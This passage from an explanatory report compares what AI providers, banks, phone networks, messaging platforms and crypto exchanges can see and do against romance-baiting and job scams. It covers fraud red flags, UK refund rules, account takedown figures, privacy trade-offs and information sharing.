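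## How does this compare with fraud detection by banks, phone networks and messaging platforms?

An AI provider may see scammers write their script before anyone has paid, but it seldom learns whether a victim lost money. A bank sees the payment and often hears from the victim afterwards, but it doesn't see the weeks of conversation that led to the transfer. Phone networks, messaging platforms and the analysts who trace cryptocurrency see other parts of the fraud.

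### Why banks struggle with willing customers

A bank's software scores each payment for fraud risk by comparing it with the customer's habits and with what the bank knows about the recipient. If Martin normally spends $80 at a time in Ohio, a $3,000 payment to a shop in Manila gets a high score. So does a transfer to an account that earlier fraud victims have reported. The bank can then delay or refuse the payment, or call Martin.

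These checks are good at catching thieves, who have to imitate the customer, but in a romance-baiting scam the customer makes the payment himself. Martin logs in from his own laptop, and if the bank calls, he confirms that he wants to invest. He may also send the money to his own account at a well-known cryptocurrency exchange and pay the scammers from there, so the bank sees a reputable recipient.

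The bank therefore needs signs that someone is deceiving its customer. FinCEN (2023), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, lists 15 red flags for romance-baiting scams. Some of them would apply to Martin, supposing he cashed in a savings certificate early to raise the $60,000:

| What Martin does | Red flag |
|---|---|
| Sends $500 to a cryptocurrency exchange | None, because the sum is small |
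| Gets $640 back | None yet |
| Cashes in the certificate before it matures | Ending savings early, out of character, to buy cryptocurrency |
| Sends $60,000 | A large transfer by someone with no history of using cryptocurrency; a small return followed by a much larger payment |
| Tries to send $9,000 more, marked "tax" | A payment for "taxes", "fees" or "penalties" |

The bank has its best chance of stopping the fraud just before the $60,000 leaves Martin's account, when three flags coincide. The "tax" payment is a clearer sign of fraud, but by then most of his money is gone. The exchange may also be better able than the bank to notice the small return, because it arrives in Martin's cryptocurrency account.

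FinCEN warns that no single flag proves fraud and that banks should consider the customer's history. A man who has just retired might well cash in his savings and buy bitcoin without being scammed. Some flags depend on what customers tell staff, such as that a new online contact recommended the investment. A bank employee who asks Martin where he heard about the trading site could learn more than the bank can from payment data, if he answers honestly.

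Banks can reduce this kind of fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim sends the money. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation that the regulator commissioned, found that losses through the Faster Payments system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after this change.

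### What phone networks can filter

A phone network can see which number sent a text, how many others it sent and how quickly. It can also compare the wording and links with those of known scams. A SIM card that sends 5,000 nearly identical job offers in an hour probably isn't for personal use, so the network can block the messages or disconnect the number.

Scammers can get around these filters by spreading the texts across many SIM cards and varying the wording, which a chatbot makes easy. They can also send small batches, like the Wrong Number message that went to eight phones at once. Once the target moves to WhatsApp, the network carries only encrypted data. AT&T and other companies that carried internet traffic from compounds in Myanmar told AP (2026) that they can't see the content.

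At least two Cambodian operations got texts past the filters, since the messages reached OpenAI investigators. Reported American losses from text message scams rose fivefold between 2020 and 2024, according to Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025). Losses might have risen even more without the filters, so the increase doesn't prove they are useless. A network's count of blocked texts would be no better a measure of success, because it would also rise if scammers sent more texts.

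### How WhatsApp finds scammers without reading their messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. To find scammers, it checks accounts when they register, while they send messages, and after other users report or block them, according to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026).

Claire's account might look suspicious at each of these points. The worker could register it on a phone already used to open forty others, then message 200 strangers in a day. Most of them wouldn't reply, and some would block the account. But an account that the scammers use only to message Martin, after he has agreed to move there from Facebook, would look much like a friend's.

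In the first half of 2025, Meta banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres. Nix reports in *Meta disrupts millions of WhatsApp scam accounts as internet schemes rise* that technical signals exposed many of them before the scammers could defraud anyone.

Meta reported removing nearly 12 million accounts across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in those six months, which leaves about 5 million on Facebook and Instagram after subtracting WhatsApp's. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) gives 10.9 million for those two services over the whole of 2025. If Meta counted the same way each time, it removed more than 5 million in the second half too. The steady removals suggest that scammers kept replacing the accounts they lost.

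The most recent large takedown total comes from an October 2026 operation against West African scam networks. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) reports the removal of more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups. Most appeared to target people in the US and UK, using profiles that impersonated Americans and Britons.

These totals count accounts, not scammers or victims, and many of the accounts may never have contacted anyone. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, mass-produced mainly in Pakistan. Meta thinks the creators were letting them age for scammers to use later. The accounts had done too little for Meta to judge them by their behaviour, but their registrations looked unusual and a program had apparently generated their names. Many of the names were combinations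 that a native Hindi speaker would be very unlikely to choose.

Platforms can't rely on user reports either. In another case, more than 500,000 accounts and pages posted AI-generated images on Facebook and told people who responded that they had won a prize. Many users took the posts for ordinary junk, so Meta thinks they may never have reported them. Meta noticed that a few devices controlled a disproportionate number of the accounts.

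It is easier for a platform to catch abuse early when it can read the content. Meta took down 92% of the scam ads it removed in 2025 before anyone reported them. Of the 4.4 million accounts WhatsApp banned in India in October 2026, it caught only 24% before a user reported them. The comparison is rough because the WhatsApp figure covers all kinds of abuse and counts accounts rather than ads.

### Following the wallets

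Martin's bank loses sight of his money once he has bought cryptocurrency with it. But most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, the blockchain. It shows how much one wallet address sent to another, though not who owns them. Analysts use it roughly like this:

1. They start with an address they know scammers use, such as the one that the fake trading site gave Martin.
2. They look for other payments into it, which may come from other victims.
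3. They group addresses that seem to have the same owner, for example because someone spent money from several of them in one transaction.
4. They follow the money until it reaches an exchange, which may know its customer's name and can freeze whatever is still in the account.

Speed matters because scammers can move stolen money quickly. FinCEN describes a case in which five Americans lost more than $10 million in 2022 through seven websites that imitated a Singaporean exchange. The scammers immediately moved the money through many private wallets and swapping services, which convert one cryptocurrency into another. The US authorities seized the websites' domain names, but FinCEN doesn't mention any money going back to the victims.

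An exchange can sometimes step in earlier, if a customer is about to pay an address it already suspects. During the October 2026 operation, Coinbase, a large American exchange, identified more than 65 people whom scammers were still defrauding, though Meta doesn't explain how. Coinbase stopped more than $415,000 in potential losses, or about $6,400 per person. That is a tiny fraction of the $10 billion or more that Americans lose to Southeast Asian scams in a year.

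### One job offer, from script to cash-out

Ruth, the school cook in Hull, lost £410 to a task scam. If it ran like the Wrong Number operation, the scammers would have used several companies' services, and each company would have seen a different part of the scam.

| When | What happens | Who could see it | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | A worker has a chatbot write the job offer | AI provider | The wording, but not who will receive it |
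| Monday | The scammers text it to thousands of British phones | Phone network | The sender, the number of texts and the wording |
| Monday | Ruth replies on WhatsApp, and a "mentor" takes over on Telegram | WhatsApp and Telegram | New accounts are contacting many strangers |
| Monday | Ruth receives £40 | Her bank | A stranger has sent her a small sum |
| Tuesday | She transfers £100 to a "merchant" | Her bank and the merchant's | She has never paid this account before, and others may have complained about it |
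| Thursday | She buys £350 of cryptocurrency and sends it to the scammers | Her bank, the exchange and blockchain analysts | This is her first purchase, and it goes to a particular wallet |
| Friday | She refuses to pay £500, and the worker pastes her angry message into the chatbot | AI provider | She says she has already paid |
| Saturday | She reports the fraud | Her bank and the police | She has lost £410 |
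| The next week | The scammers sell the cryptocurrency | An exchange and blockchain analysts | Where the money went, and perhaps who collected it |

The AI provider has the first chance to stop the scam, but on Sunday it sees only an advert for part-time work. By Monday night, the same user may be translating replies from thirty new recruits, which is much more suspicious. If the user translates Ruth's angry message with another tool, the provider may never learn that she paid.

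On Tuesday, Ruth's bank saw only a £100 payment to a new account, which is how many people pay a plumber. It can be certain of the scam on Saturday, but by then it is too late to prevent the loss.

### What each party can know and do

| | AI provider | Bank | Phone network | Messaging platform | Exchange or blockchain analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it observes** | Prompts, replies and account activity | Payments, logins and what customers tell staff | Senders, volumes and wording of texts | Registrations, devices, contact patterns and user reports | Transfers between wallets; exchanges also know their customers |
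| **Stage of the scam** | Script and conversation | Payment | First contact | First contact and trust-building | Payment and laundering |
| **Confirmation of fraud** | Rare, unless the scammers paste it in | Common, once a customer complains | Rare | Sometimes, from user reports | The payment is visible, but not the lie behind it |
| **Cost of a false alarm** | Lost account, chats or business software | Delayed or refused payment | Undelivered text or disconnected number | Lost contact with friends and customers | Frozen funds |
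| **Available action** | Refuse requests, ban accounts, pass on leads | Warn, delay, refuse, report | Block texts and numbers | Warn users, ban accounts, close groups | Exchanges can block or freeze; analysts can pass on findings |
| **Legal duty** | No clear duty to detect or report scams | US: report suspicions. UK: refund many victims | Varies by country | Varies by country | US exchanges must report suspicions |

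A bank can ask the suspected victim whether something is wrong. An AI provider usually can't reach the victim and deals only with the suspected scammer, who has every reason to lie. Messaging platforms can contact both sides, so they can warn the suspected victim even when they aren't sure enough to ban the suspected scammer.

False alarms can harm users. In August 2026, WhatsApp locked an unknown number of people out of their accounts while it reviewed their activity and devices. One user wrote that their work depended on the app. A spokesperson admitted that the company sometimes bans accounts by mistake, according to Business Today's *WhatsApp puts multiple accounts under review, access blocked to messaging app* (2026).

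The companies publish little about how often this happens. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion pieces, that could mean up to 200 million mistakes. The percentage is also a share of all content rather than of removals, so a user whose post was removed can't use it to judge how likely the removal was to be a mistake. OpenAI's scam cases don't include an error rate.

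### Who has to act, and who pays?

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the government if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves money from crime, and they must keep the supporting documents for five years. A report can help an investigation, but filing one doesn't get Martin's $60,000 back. The duty covers financial institutions, so it doesn't apply to a company that only supplies a chatbot.

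British banks must also refund victims of APP fraud up to £85,000 unless the customer was grossly negligent, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers.

Many losses fall outside the rule. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026) reports that the share of all APP losses that banks refunded rose only from 54% to 65%, even though the rate for covered claims reached 97%. Whether the true rate for covered claims is 88% or 97%, an overall rate of 65% means that at least a quarter of losses fall outside the rule. The rule doesn't cover international payments, so a Briton who wires money straight to a foreign account may get nothing back.

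The refunds seem to have changed how banks behave. Firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, though firms with an unusually bad record often improve anyway. The regulator found no sign that customers had become significantly less careful, which was a worry about promising them their money back.

According to AP, companies that do too little to prevent scams can face financial penalties under rules introduced by the UK, the EU, Australia and Singapore, while US officials mostly ask technology companies to cooperate voluntarily. It is unclear whether any of these rules would make an AI provider look for scammers or report them. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their bans as enforcement of their own policies.

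So a British bank might owe Martin a refund, but an AI provider that misses his scammer doesn't. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told AP that American technology companies have no reason to spend a dollar on preventing scams while "the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". His argument leaves out the damage to a company's reputation, but the companies still decide for themselves how much to spend.

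Platforms that sell advertising can profit from scams. Meta projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to a Reuters investigation that Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* summarises. An AI provider loses less revenue by banning scammers, since many of them use free accounts, though banning a reseller that pays for thousands of accounts would cost it more.

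Publicity may push companies to act where the law doesn't. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims, according to *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Chatbots probably won't feature much in that data, because a victim can tell his bank that he met the scammer on Facebook but wouldn't know that the scammer used ChatGPT to write to him.

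### Should a provider search private chats for scams?

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and a provider looking for scammers may search all of these conversations. Scammers are so rare among users that even a good filter flags mostly honest people, and an employee may then read their private conversations. Once a company has built such a system, a government could demand that the company use it to look for political critics.

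The victim also has a privacy interest. Martin never agreed to an AI company's terms, but the company holds what he wrote about his late wife because the worker pasted it into the chatbot.

A provider can reply that its computers have to process every message to answer it. Unlike WhatsApp, it doesn't need to weaken encryption to look for abuse. It can start with account data, such as forty accounts that share a payment card, and let employees open the chats only when several signals suggest abuse or a credible tip arrives. Martin would probably also rather have an investigator read his messages than lose $60,000.

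This reply doesn't settle everything, because a provider can answer a message without storing it for months or searching it later. Account data alone will also miss a careful scam office whose workers all appear to be separate users, so the provider will always be tempted to read more messages.

WhatsApp has found a way to avoid this conflict, but a chatbot company can't easily copy it. *Meta outlines updated scam alert system coming to WhatsApp* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an optional feature that downloads a small model to the user's phone. The model checks messages from people outside the user's contacts for patterns Meta learned from reported scams. If a message looks like a scam, only the user sees the warning, and the text never leaves the phone. Messenger also warns the user about a suspicious chat, but it asks whether they want to share recent messages for an AI review.

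Both features work because the person who turns them on wants protection. A scammer would leave such a feature off, so an AI provider can't limit its investigations to users who consent.

Monitoring is easiest to justify when the search is narrow. If WhatsApp passes on a phone number from a known scam, the chatbot provider has good grounds to read chats from the few accounts that mention it. Letting employees read every flagged translation would be much harder to justify. With either method, honest users need a quick way to appeal.

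### What sharing signals adds

If the AI provider recognised Ruth's job offer on Sunday and sent the wording to British phone networks, they could block the text on Monday before it reached her. The provider could also share any fake company names, website addresses or wallet numbers from the scammers' chats. In return, a bank could tell the provider that customers had lost money to an account named in those chats, giving the provider confirmation it usually lacks.

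Leads from the police can help a platform find more suspicious accounts. For each suspicious account or page the Singapore police flagged, Meta acted against four more, according to The Straits Times' *3.6m ‘shell pages’ on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (2026). The total for the first half of 2026 was about 113,000 accounts and pages. At that ratio, the police flagged about 22,600 and Meta found the rest. In July, again with information from the police, Meta also acted against 3.64 million empty pages that syndicates had apparently left to age.

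Several schemes now exist for sharing such leads. Meta exchanges them with more than 95 partners, partly through the Global Signal Exchange, and says this has led directly to the removal of hundreds of thousands of accounts, web addresses and other items. A legal safe harbour, section 314(b), protects American banks that share information about suspected money laundering with one another. FinCEN strongly encourages this sharing but doesn't require it.

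The Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud, which OpenAI and others signed in March 2026, also commits them to sharing information on scam trends and detection while protecting users' privacy (Kovacs, *Google, Meta, Microsoft Among Signatories of Pact to Combat Scams*). They will do this mainly through the Global Signal Exchange, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

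The accord's 11 signatories include Pinterest and the jeans maker Levi Strauss, but no bank, phone network or cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic and Telegram haven't signed it either. The accord therefore lacks the companies best placed to confirm that someone has paid, as well as an app to which scammers often move their targets.

The October 2026 operation included more of the companies involved, with OpenAI, Coinbase and Starlink taking part alongside Meta, Google, Microsoft and police from several countries. The National Crime Agency's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown on fraud* reports 28 arrests in Ghana and Nigeria, 117 people identified as trafficking victims and $11 million that authorities might be able to freeze. Neither the agency nor Meta explains what OpenAI contributed.

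Few of the removals in the agency's figures are tied to a known complaint. Meta disabled just over 1,110 Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with data from Report Fraud, the British service that takes victims' reports. That is about 0.03% of the 3.7 million items it removed. Outsiders can't check whether the others belonged to scammers, though they may well have.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If an AI provider wrongly marks an exporter's phone number as a scammer's and passes it on, the exporter could lose his chatbot, his WhatsApp account and a customer's payment in the same week. He would have to appeal to three companies, two of which had relied on the first one's report without checking it.
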